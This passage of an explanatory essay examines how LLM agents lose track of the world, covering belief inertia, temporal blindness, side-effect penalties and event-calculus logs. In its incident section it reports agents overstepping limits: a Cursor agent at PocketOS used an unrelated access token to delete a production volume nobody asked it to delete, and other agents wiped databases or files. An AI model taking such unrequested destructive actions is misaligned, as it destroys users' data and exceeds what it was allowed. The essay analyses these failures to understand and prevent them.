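An agent can overlook information it received only one step earlier. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one. They call the underlying problem belief inertia, meaning the agent sticks to what it expected despite seeing something else.

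They collected 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation, and probed what each agent believed at three moments: before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. To do this, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and read the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

$$\beta(h,q) = \big[\ell_{yes}(h,q) - \ell_{no}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{yes}(\emptyset,q) - \ell_{no}(\emptyset,q)\big]$$

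The first bracket measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" after history $h$. Subtracting the second bracket removes the model's leaning when it sees question $q$ with no history, since a model may favor "yes" whatever the facts. Multiplying the difference by +1 if the true answer is yes, and by −1 if it is no, makes the result positive when the belief is correct.

Before the action, this number was close to zero, so the agents had no firm belief. After the action, it became strongly negative, even though the agents had not yet seen the result. When they saw the result, it rose slightly but stayed negative.

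The researchers selected cases where the agent ignored the result, so a wrong belief at the end is unsurprising. The timing is more informative, because it shows that the agents were mostly holding on to a prediction they had just made rather than a fact that used to be true. They needed to correct a mistaken belief, unlike the assistant in the Seattle example, which needed to update an outdated one. It is unclear why the prediction outweighs the result inside the network.

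When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and their success rates rose markedly. The agents could therefore choose well when their beliefs were correct. The description may also have helped by restating the crucial observation in plain words just before the agent chose its next action.

Outside an experiment, nobody can give the agent the true state of the world. The proposed remedy is for the agent to write down what it expected, compare that with the result, and then write a new description of the world to replace the full history. With this method, a trained 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received instructions but no training, improved from 47.6% to 49.8%, which is too little to rule out chance. Telling it to reflect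 several times instead gave 46.3% and used more tokens, so extra thinking alone did not help.

### Losing track of time

The situation calculus does not represent the passage of time unless somebody adds it to the theory, so waiting for a minute and waiting for a year lead to the same situation. An agent's transcript likewise does not record how much time passed between messages if they have no timestamps.

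Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents take elapsed time into account. They wrote and generated 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from stock markets to archives. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. At least five people judged whether each version needed a new tool call, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which opinion was clear.

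Each agent's score is the average of its accuracy when people wanted a new call and its accuracy when they did not, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The three versions of a conversation look identical to a model that can't see the time, so its low score is not a failure of reasoning. Timestamps gave the models the missing information, but none scored above 65%.

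Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought the call was necessary. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for time. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A reminder to be aware of elapsed time barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

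Training on part of the data greatly improved small open models, so the weakness is probably not deep. Newer models may have largely overcome it, since everything in this test dates from 2025 or earlier.

### When the world changes by itself

In most agent benchmarks, nothing happens unless the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its agents use a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, messages and a calendar. The simulation runs on a platform described in *ARE* (2025), where scheduled events change the apps' state during a task. The clock also keeps running while the model generates a response. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent must change the calendar if the friend replies with a different property or time.

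GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 69.2% of tasks that required only a long series of actions and 40.4% of those that required adapting to events. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking completed 62.1% and 42.1%, respectively. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the need to adapt may not explain the whole drop.

On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at the same setting scored 0.0%. When the researchers removed the delay caused by its thinking, it scored 34.4%. While an agent thinks, the information it has already read gets older, and a static benchmark can't measure the harm this does. These models are from 2025, but any model that takes time to think faces the same trade-off between thinking longer and acting on current information.

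Gaia2 also has a notification policy, which determines which events the agent is told about without having to check. In the main tests, agents received alerts for high-priority events but not for minor ones. An agent that misses a change may therefore have ignored an alert or never received one. Running the same tasks under different policies would show how many failures are due to missing alerts.

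### Which failures could better reasoning prevent?

The cases fit the earlier classification of failures as follows:

| Case | What the agent had to go on | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The move to Portland | A message that implies the change | Persistence error |
| The broken leg | A message about the cause, but not the effect | Missed consequence |
| The knife on the table | The observation itself | A misread result, which lies outside the frame problem |
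| An old stock price | At most, a timestamp showing how old it is | Unseen change |
| An event without an alert | Nothing | Unseen change |

Agents can also go wrong after identifying the change. A model may answer correctly about the broken leg when asked, then plan a week of cycling. Like Dennett's first robot, it has the fact but fails to use it. This is the philosophers' version of the frame problem, and the gap between Gemini's 92% on direct questions and 71% on open requests gives a rough idea of how large the problem is for type I conflicts.

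Better reasoning could prevent all of these failures except those caused by changes the agent couldn't see. When an outdated note was the only information the Qwen3 models in *The Memory Trust Gap* had, they followed it between 92% and 100% of the time, and they had no grounds for doing anything else.

In the wrong-database case, an agent that receives no message about the deployment has exactly the same context as it would if the connection had not changed, so it cannot infer from that context whether the connection has changed. The agent can still infer that the connection might have changed, because hours have passed or because colleagues often deploy on that day, but it needs a message or a new check of the connection to know.

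## When is a harmful side effect a failure to track the world?

A harmful side effect is a failure to track the world if the agent would have avoided it with the right facts. In four incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, coding agents destroyed files or whole databases. Wrong facts appear to have contributed to three of them, and there is too little evidence to tell whether they contributed to the fourth. Correct facts would not always have been enough to prevent the harm. An agent can predict an effect perfectly and still cause it because its instructions don't identify that effect as harmful. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, a problem much like the frame problem.

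### Four ways to take down a website

In the database example, the agent can take the public site down in four ways:

- **Mistaken target:** it thinks it is connected to staging and wipes production.
- **Missed indirect effect:** it knows it is wiping production, but not that the site depends on production.
- **Unmet precondition:** it means to replace production's data, wipes the old data, and then finds that it has no permission to load the new data.
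- **Discounted effect:** it knows the site will go down and does not count that as harm.

Giving the agent correct facts would prevent every case except the discounted effect. Those facts have to cover how actions change the world as well as its current state. For example, an agent may know exactly what a database contains and still not know what a command will do to it.

A real incident can be tested by imagining the same agent with the same instructions but correct facts, and asking whether it would still have acted as it did. That requires knowing what the agent believed, and often the only evidence is the explanation it wrote afterwards. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, one programmer found such explanations useful because the model can read a long transcript faster than a person can. Another replied that the model would make up something plausible. Both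 have a point, because a model can report from the transcript that it ran no check before deleting something, but its account of why is a reconstruction.

### The missing folder

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6120* (2025), a copy of a news story about Gupta's post-mortem, the agent said it could not rename a folder from inside it and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran the command to create the folder, assumed the command had worked, and moved the files. When Gupta looked for the new folder, it wasn't there, and the agent could not find the files either.

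Gupta's explanation is that when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command gives the file the folder's name. Each file would then have overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. However, Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. On Hacker News, one reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name, while another thought it would have created the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left one file behind, and that the output showed no such file. It is therefore unclear what happened to the files.

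The agent's own account was also tentative. Slashdot quotes it as writing that the folder's creation "likely failed silently". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025) records that Gupta filed a bug report with what he presents as the full transcript, which is better evidence than this quotation.

If the folder was missing, the side effect came from an unmet precondition. The agent could have discovered this by listing the parent folder, and it would then almost certainly not have moved the files. It assumed that an action had worked, like the agent that loads new data after a wipe that silently failed. This differs from a persistence error, in which an agent carries an old fact forward for too long.

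*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's bug report on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, describes a similar loss with a clearer mechanism. The agent wrote a renaming script for the Bash shell, but the computer was running zsh. The variable that should have held part of each new name was empty, so every file got the same name and replaced the previous one, leaving one image out of about 883. The script would have worked in Bash, and the agent could have run a single command to check which shell it was using.

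### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the AI Incident Database's date), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a delete command.

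Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The command took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the command deleted them too, and the newest backup PocketOS still had was three months old. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, reproduces the same command, so Crane is not the only source for the deletion. A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway had restored the data.

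The only evidence of what the agent believed is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked for one. It said it had guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", without checking whether staging and production shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. The agent may have deleted the wrong volume, one that belonged to production alone, or it may have deleted the volume it intended to and missed the effect on production, which shared it. Either way, the loss of the backups was an indirect effect that the agent could have looked up in Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

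The effect of a deletion also depended on how it was requested. Railway explained in a reply on its help forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that deletions through its web dashboard already had a grace period, while the command the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added a two-day delay to that command too. Before the change, an agent that knew about the grace period only from the dashboard would have had the wrong effect rule for its own action.

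If the agent had had the facts right, it probably would not have deleted the production database. But deleting the volume would have been unacceptable even if it had held only staging data, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. An agent that knew the volume held only staging data might still have deleted it and destroyed a colleague's test data. The PocketOS incident therefore involves a discounted effect as well as a wrong fact, because the agent intended to delete a volume and did not treat that as needing permission.

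### A comparison that emptied a database

Three months later, Claude Opus 5 wiped the production database of a personal website. The developer gave a first-hand account on Reddit. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of that post, in which the developer complains that the agent needed only ten minutes. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account based on the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The headline includes the agent's message to the developer, which said that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame.

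The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure (migrations). Prisma works out what the structure should be by replaying all past migrations in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt its tables from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

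Antipov concludes that the agent took production for a temporary environment, which would make this a mistaken target. The command fits that explanation, but the agent may instead have known that the address was production's and not known that Prisma empties a shadow database. A command called `diff` sounds as if it only compares things. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that Prisma emptied the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that doesn't use shadow databases, and he blames such accidents on tools rather than agents.

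The two explanations call for different corrections. An agent with the wrong target needs to know which database the address leads to, which is a fact about the current state. If the agent instead misunderstands `diff`, it needs the effect rule that running `diff` with database $d$ as the shadow makes Empty($d$) true. Without that rule, its successor state axiom for Empty is incomplete, and it will keep deducing that production is full however well it tracks everything else.

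The agent could have found either piece of information. Prisma's documentation, which Madden quotes, warned developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases. In the wrong-database example, which looks similar, a colleague had moved the connection without telling the agent. Nothing in the accounts of this incident suggests that anything had changed without the agent's knowledge, so there is no sign of a stale belief.

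### 48,218 files

In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The only source was the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

The agent deleted about 470 files a second, so it can't have considered each one separately, and the mistake was probably in a single command or script. Many different mistakes can produce such a command. The agent may have run a cleanup in the wrong folder, deleted a folder without realizing that it contained links to other files, or relied on a backup that did not exist. It may also have known exactly which files it was deleting and assumed that nobody needed them. Correct facts would have helped in every case but the last, and without the transcript there is no good reason to favor any one explanation.

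| Incident | Likely kind of side effect | Evidence for what the agent believed | Would correct facts have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Unmet precondition | The user's transcript and the agent's tentative explanation | Almost certainly |
| PocketOS | Mistaken target or missed indirect effect, plus a discounted effect | The agent's explanation | The loss of production, probably; the unrequested deletion, no |
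| Claude Opus 5 | Mistaken target or missed effect of a command | The command and the agent's admission | Yes, if they included what the command does |
| 48,218 files | Unknown | None beyond a deleted post | Unknown |

### What a perfect axiom leaves out

Suppose an agent makes none of these mistakes. It has the correct successor state axiom for Down and knows that it is connected to production. Putting `wipe` into the axiom as the action gives:

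$$\mathrm{Down}(do(\mathrm{wipe},s)) \equiv \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production},s) \vee \mathrm{Down}(s)$$

After a wipe, the site is down if and only if the agent was connected to production or the site was already down. The agent can therefore prove that wiping will take the site down. But the axiom doesn't mark this outcome as bad, and the formula would be the same if Down stood for something harmless, such as a screensaver switching off.

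The agent's goal has to specify whether the outage matters. Suppose the goal is that staging should be full of new data, and compare two plans. In the first, the agent points at staging, wipes it and loads the data. In the second, it points at production and wipes it before doing the same work on staging. Both plans achieve the goal, and the axioms predict every effect of both. A planner would normally choose the first because it is shorter. But if the new data did not fit on the disk and wiping production freed enough space, the planner would have a reason to choose the second.

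The user could add "and the site must stay up" to the goal. That rules out this plan, but not one that keeps the site up and deletes last year's orders, or one that frees space by removing the security logs. With 2,000 facts to protect, the user would have to decide for each one whether the agent may change it.

The rules at PocketOS had this weakness. In its explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git stores versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule to the volume too, as the agent did in its explanation, but whoever wrote the rule had listed only the dangers they had in mind. An agent can also lose a good instruction, as when compaction dropped a user's request to wait for her approval and her agent began deleting her inbox.

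### "Leave everything else alone"

Researchers described this problem well before language models could run commands. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and the designer may not be able to anticipate and penalize every kind of damage. A goal that mentions only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. A footnote in the paper says this problem seems intuitively related to the frame problem.

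Two later papers also relate the side effects problem to the frame problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) do so in the introduction to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, citing McCarthy and Hayes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) develop the comparison furthest in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They write that a reward usually specifies what to do but may omit the "frame properties", the things that should stay as they are.

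The comparison is good up to a point. An action changes few facts and leaves many unchanged. Likewise, a task calls for few changes, and there are many things the agent should not touch while doing it. Nobody can write a complete list of the facts an action leaves unchanged or of the things an agent should leave alone.

But the logicians' solution doesn't carry over. Inertia is a claim about the world, and it is mostly true, since moving a chair doesn't change its colour. If a successor state axiom omits a cause, experiments can reveal the omission. "Nothing else *should* change" is a claim about what people want, and it is often false. A user who asks for a staging refresh doesn't mind if the agent creates log files, uses network capacity or deletes its own temporary files. Finding out which changes a user does mind takes information about the user, which experiments on the database can't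 provide.

### Penalizing lost options

One response is to penalize the agent for changing the world more than it needs to, so that designers don't have to list everything that matters. Amodei and colleagues discuss this idea and its main difficulty, which is choosing what state to compare the result with. If the agent must keep the world close to its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the database example, it might undo a colleague's deployment.

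Krakovna and colleagues separate a side-effect penalty into a baseline and a measure of the difference from it, and show that each can go wrong. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant has an incentive to stop a customer from eating, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without its help. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as damage.

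To measure the difference, they count the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can reach $s$ from $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can reach $s$ from $x$ and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward goes down in proportion to $d$.

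In the database example, this measure rightly penalizes wiping production, but it gives the same penalty for wiping staging, which the user asked for. Suppose each database can hold its original data, hold new test data, or be empty, which gives nine combinations. The agent can wipe a database or load test data at any time, but it cannot restore original data. If it does nothing, it can still reach all nine combinations. If it wipes production, it loses the three in which production holds its original data, so the penalty is 3/9. If it wipes staging, it loses the three in which staging holds its original data, and the penalty is the same because the measure does not distinguish old test data from customers' records.

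The outage adds nothing to the penalty because the site is down exactly when production is empty, and the agent can end that at any time by loading test data. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but it brings back the question of what people care about, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

A side-effect penalty also depends on state tracking. Even if the penalty measures harm perfectly, an agent that wrongly believes it is connected to the staging database will calculate the penalty for wiping staging, decide the task justifies it, and wipe production.

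### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Shah and colleagues look for the missing information in the environment. People have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so its condition is evidence of what they want. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, somebody must have been walking around it.

Their algorithm assumes that a person acted for some number of steps before the robot started. For each possible set of preferences, it calculates how likely it is that a person with those preferences would have left the world in its present state, and it favors the preferences that make this state most likely. In small simulated environments, the robot learned to go around the vase without any instruction about vases. It did not learn to protect a vase the person had no reason to go near, because that vase would be intact whether or not anyone cared about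 it.

This approach can distinguish the two databases, which the reachability measure could not. Production holds years of orders, and people back it up and repair it when it breaks, whereas engineers empty staging every few weeks. An agent that knew this history could infer that production matters and staging's old contents do not. But this calculation needs a model of how the environment works and what people have been doing in it. Building such a model is feasible for a small grid and much harder for a company's computer systems.

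Language models have read a great deal about what people value, so few would need to be told that customers' records matter more than test data. When asked to explain itself, the agent at PocketOS described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". It could judge the harm, but it did not apply that judgment before acting. In the tests with outdated facts, models likewise recognized a change when asked about it but ignored it in their plans.

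### Measuring changes that nobody asked for

Benchmarks avoid an endless list of forbidden changes by listing the allowed ones instead. AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024), which gives agents tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping, compares the apps' databases before and after each task and treats any change the test doesn't allow as collateral damage. This borrows the idea behind successor state axioms. It works because only the agent acts in the simulation and the test writers know every database table. On a company's real servers, the same comparison would also include changes made by colleagues.

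Madden describes a similar idea in the new version of Prisma. Older tools had options such as `--accept-data-loss`, which gave consent to whatever data loss followed. In the new version, an agent can consent only to the destructive changes listed in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column. This limits the damage from a missed effect, because the agent hasn't consented to anything that isn't listed. It doesn't help if the agent sees that the plan will drop a table and doesn't care about the loss.

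In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the 2026 benchmark of office tasks, most unauthorized changes in successful runs followed ambiguous requests. This suggests that mistaken information about the world is not the main cause of unauthorized changes. An agent can have accurate information about every calendar and mailbox and still be unable to tell which meeting the user wants to cancel.

The agent could have made the unauthorized changes that followed clear requests because it had the facts wrong or because it gave too little weight to the effects. Comparing databases cannot distinguish these causes, because an accidental change leaves the same trace as a deliberate one. An experiment like the one Rakhsha and colleagues ran on games could distinguish them. Before each action, the harness would give the agent the true state of the apps and a complete list of what the action would change. Unauthorized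 changes that disappeared under these conditions would be failures to track the world, while those that remained would be choices the agent made knowing the consequences.

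## Can a log of events tell an agent what is true now?

An agent can work out what is true now from a log only if the log includes every event that matters, including other people's actions, and records what each event actually did. The agent also needs effect rules to work out how those events changed the state of the world. Recent agent software carefully logs what the agent did and what its tools returned. These logs help in resuming a task after a crash and finding out later what went wrong, but they leave out events such as a colleague's deployment unless somebody arranges to include them.

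### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a logic for narratives and database updates. In *Database Updates in the Event Calculus* (1992), Kowalski explains that ordinary updates lose the distinction between a change in the world and a change of belief. When Bob gives a book to John, a conventional database deletes the entry for Bob's ownership and adds one for John's. It would take the same two steps to correct a mistake if the book had been John's all along. In the event calculus, the user only adds a description of the event, and general rules about giving imply that John now has the book and Bob doesn't.

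A theory in this calculus has three parts, as *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) sets out: general axioms that apply to any subject, the causal laws of the domain (its effect rules), and a narrative of what happened. An agent's log can serve as the narrative. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses these predicates:

- $\mathrm{Happens}(a,t)$: event $a$ occurs at time $t$.
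- $\mathrm{Initiates}(a,f,t)$: if $a$ occurs at $t$, fluent $f$ becomes true.
- $\mathrm{Terminates}(a,f,t)$: if $a$ occurs at $t$, fluent $f$ becomes false.
- $\mathrm{HoldsAt}(f,t)$: fluent $f$ is true at $t$.
- $\mathrm{Clipped}(t_1,f,t_2)$: some event between $t_1$ and $t_2$ terminates $f$.

The core rule is that a fluent holds at a time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it:

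$$\mathrm{HoldsAt}(f,t_2) \leftarrow \mathrm{Happens}(a,t_1) \wedge \mathrm{Initiates}(a,f,t_1) \wedge t_1 < t_2 \wedge \neg\mathrm{Clipped}(t_1,f,t_2)$$

A similar rule covers fluents that were true at the start. A fluent becomes true just after the event that initiates it, so if an agent wipes a database at time 7, the database is not empty until time 8.

To use the core rule, a reasoner must establish that no event terminated the fluent, but a log lists only the events that did happen. Shanahan therefore adds two default assumptions, that events have no effects except those in the effect rules and that no events occurred except those in the narrative. He applies the first assumption to the effect rules alone, separately from the narrative. This avoids the Yale shooting problem, because a reasoner can no longer assume that waiting unloaded the gun and conclude that the man survived.

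Questions about the present also take little computation to answer. In the situation calculus, a reasoner carries a fact forward one action at a time. Kowalski instead proposes filing each event under the fluents (facts that can change over time) that it starts or ends. An agent at step 300 would then find out what it is connected to by looking up the last event that changed the connection, however many steps ago that was.

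### The missing line

The wrong-database example needs these rules, where $\mathrm{repoint}(d)$ is a deployment that moves the agent's connection to database $d$:

- $\mathrm{Initiates}(\mathrm{point}(d), \mathrm{Target}(d), t)$, and the same for $\mathrm{repoint}(d)$.
- $\mathrm{Terminates}(\mathrm{point}(e), \mathrm{Target}(d), t) \leftarrow e \neq d$, and the same for $\mathrm{repoint}(e)$.
- $\mathrm{Initiates}(\mathrm{wipe}, \mathrm{Empty}(d), t) \leftarrow \mathrm{HoldsAt}(\mathrm{Target}(d), t)$.
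- $\mathrm{HoldsAt}(\mathrm{Down}, t) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{HoldsAt}(\mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}), t)$.

Both databases start out full. The log contains $\mathrm{Happens}(\mathrm{point}(\mathrm{staging}), 1)$ and $\mathrm{Happens}(\mathrm{wipe}, 7)$. At time 5 a colleague's deployment moved the connection to production, but the log has no line for it. A reasoner can now work out where the connection led at time 7:

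1. The agent pointed at staging at time 1, which initiated Target(staging).
2. The log contains no event between times 1 and 7. If the log is complete, nothing terminated Target(staging), so $\mathrm{Clipped}(1, \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{staging}), 7)$ is false.
3. By the core rule, $\mathrm{HoldsAt}(\mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{staging}), 7)$.

It follows that the wipe emptied staging and the public site is still up. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is false because the log was not complete. Adding the missing line, $\mathrm{Happens}(\mathrm{repoint}(\mathrm{production}), 5)$, changes the result:

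1. The deployment terminated Target(staging) at time 5, so $\mathrm{Clipped}(1, \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{staging}), 7)$ is true and the earlier argument fails.
2. The deployment also initiated Target(production), and nothing happened between times 5 and 7, so $\mathrm{HoldsAt}(\mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production}), 7)$.
3. The wipe therefore initiated Empty(production), which holds at time 8.
4. Since production is empty at time 8, the site is down.

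The last step needs no effect rule for Down. Kowalski applies inertia only to fluents that events initiate directly and recalculates the others from them, so in the theory the site is up again as soon as somebody refills production.

The missing line is useful even if it arrives late. In the situation calculus, every situation is a sequence of actions, so inserting an action in the middle changes all the situations after it. The event calculus accepts events in any order. If the agent learns at time 9 of the deployment at time 5, it can add the line and correct its conclusions about time 7. The correction would help an investigator, but it would come too late to prevent production from being emptied.

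A log entry doesn't change what the agent concludes unless a rule matches it. Real deployment logs tend to contain entries like "deployed version 2.3". Without a rule connecting that version to the agent's database connection, the agent will still conclude that it is connected to staging.

### Finding out that an event is missing

Kowalski warns that the core rule gives wrong answers when information is incomplete. Suppose a log records that Bob gave a book to John and that Mary later gave it to Bob. John must have given it to Mary in between, but that event is missing. The rule implies that John and Bob both have the book, because Mary's gift ended only her own possession. A program could detect this mistake, since a book can't be in two places at once. It couldn't detect the mistake in the database log this way, because the recorded events, pointing at staging and then wiping it, don't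 contradict each other.

The agent can discover the error by observation. If it checks its connection at time 6 and finds that it leads to production, this contradicts what the log implies. Something must have moved the connection between times 1 and 6, and the effect rules suggest a deployment. The agent can then use the log to narrow down which of its commands may have gone to the wrong database.

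Kowalski also mentions letting each fluent persist only for a reasonable period. If connections persisted for only four units of time, the log would no longer imply at time 7 that the agent was connected to staging, and the agent would have to check. This would have prevented the accident, but one would still have happened if the deployment had come at time 2 and the wipe at time 4. Somebody also has to choose a limit for every fluent.

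### What agent logs guarantee

Event sourcing is a software technique in which a program adds events to a log, never changes old ones, and computes the current state from the log. Several recent agent designs use this technique. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a framework for coding agents that stores messages, tool calls and results as events. To resume an interrupted conversation, the framework replays these events in less than 20 milliseconds.

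*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which computes a graph of an agent's goals, documents and findings from its log. The same log always produces the same graph, and every item in the graph records which event led to it. In a demonstration with 671 events, a reader can trace each claim in an investment memo back to the model call that produced it. Nakajima does not claim that this improves the agent's accuracy.

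*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) tests a system of the same name on two software projects. Agents can't write to the project themselves, so they propose changes, and a conventional program validates, logs and applies them, then computes an updated task list. In the larger project, four agents worked on 50 tasks and produced 86 events. To check that the task list matches the log, the program replays the log and compares hashes (short codes computed from the data). A match doesn't show that the software works, or that nobody has edited the files since. The paper reports 31 tasks as done, but the log has only 30 completions. This may be because one task was done before the log began.

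These systems all have effect rules, written as code that turns events into a state. But most of that state is the agent's own, such as its conversation and task list. The log can be a complete record of these because only the agent's software changes them. A company's database has other users, whose actions aren't recorded in the agent's log.

When ActiveGraph replays a run, it reuses the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, so it makes no new observations. If it replayed the database task, it would get the confirmation from time 1 that the connection leads to staging, even if the connection had since moved. An auditor needs that old result to see what information the agent had, but it doesn't show where the connection leads now.

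The same limit affects "forking", where ActiveGraph copies a log up to a chosen event and continues from there. Nakajima recommends this for finding out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It works in the demonstration, where the tools return stored documents. But if somebody forked the database task's log at the event just before the wipe, the new log would show data in the production database that no longer exists.

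Durable execution systems such as Temporal and Restate log the result of each step to avoid repeating work after a crash. They run the program again, using the logged results for steps that had already finished. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogAct* that developers have to lay out the steps in advance and write instructions for undoing each one. An agent, however, decides each step as it goes and may write new code for it.

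One system, developed at Meta, logs each intended action before running it and the result afterwards. After a crash, the agent reads the last intention and then runs commands to find out how far the action got. In one test, an agent that was computing checksums for a large set of files resumed without redoing any work. It needed the log to know what to check, but the log alone couldn't show how far it had got. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes going further and comparing the world with the agent's prediction after every committed action, but nobody has built this design yet.

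*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that writes every action to the log before starting it. A formal proof shows that the system starts each action only once, which is an unusually strong guarantee. However, the action and the record of its result are separate operations, and a crash can come between them. Eisenach and colleagues say that the log recovers the conversation but can't ensure that an outside service acted exactly once.

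Both L3M and LogAct can add messages from other people and agents to the log, so a company could have its deployment software notify every agent whose connection it moves. The log would then record the move, but someone has to anticipate that agents need to hear about deployments.

### Attempts and outcomes

Under the core rule, $\mathrm{Happens}(\mathrm{wipe}, 7)$ means that the wipe worked. According to *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge* (Vaezian, 2019), the original event calculus assumed that every event was possible at any time, and the situation calculus has a similar weakness. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to carry an object to the next room, but the object is glued to the floor. The standard axioms still imply that the object ends up in the next room. The Gemini CLI agent apparently made the same mistake when it tried to create a folder, assumed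 that the attempt had worked, and moved files there.

Vaezian suggests reading Happens as an attempt and adding the conditions for success to the effect rules. A wipe would then empty the database only if the agent's account had permission to delete data, and otherwise nothing would change. This raises the qualification problem again, and it doesn't cover a wipe that fails after deleting half the data. It is simpler to log the result of each attempt and apply the effect rules to those results.

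When an agent gets no response, the action may have had no effect, or it may have worked and the confirmation got lost (*KedgeFlow*, 2026). KedgeFlow, a control system for companies' agents, can crash at five points that leave an attempt without a recorded outcome. These range from before it contacts the outside service to after the service has replied but before KedgeFlow has saved the reply.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) recommends logging an action before it runs. If a crash leaves the action without a result, Joshi recommends marking its outcome as unknown so that the agent checks before repeating it. A recorded result can also be wrong. One common fault Joshi lists is an error that the harness handles internally and then stores as "completed". Joshi's own harness stored a model reply as complete although the connection had closed partway through.

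In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how well agents cope with unknown outcomes. Nine recent models carried out office tasks, such as charging customers and posting announcements, using six simulated services that sometimes failed. Li compared each of the 25,930 runs with a complete record of what the services had actually done. The strongest models were instructed to do everything exactly once. When an action had worked but the confirmation was lost, they repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked and saw that it had worked.

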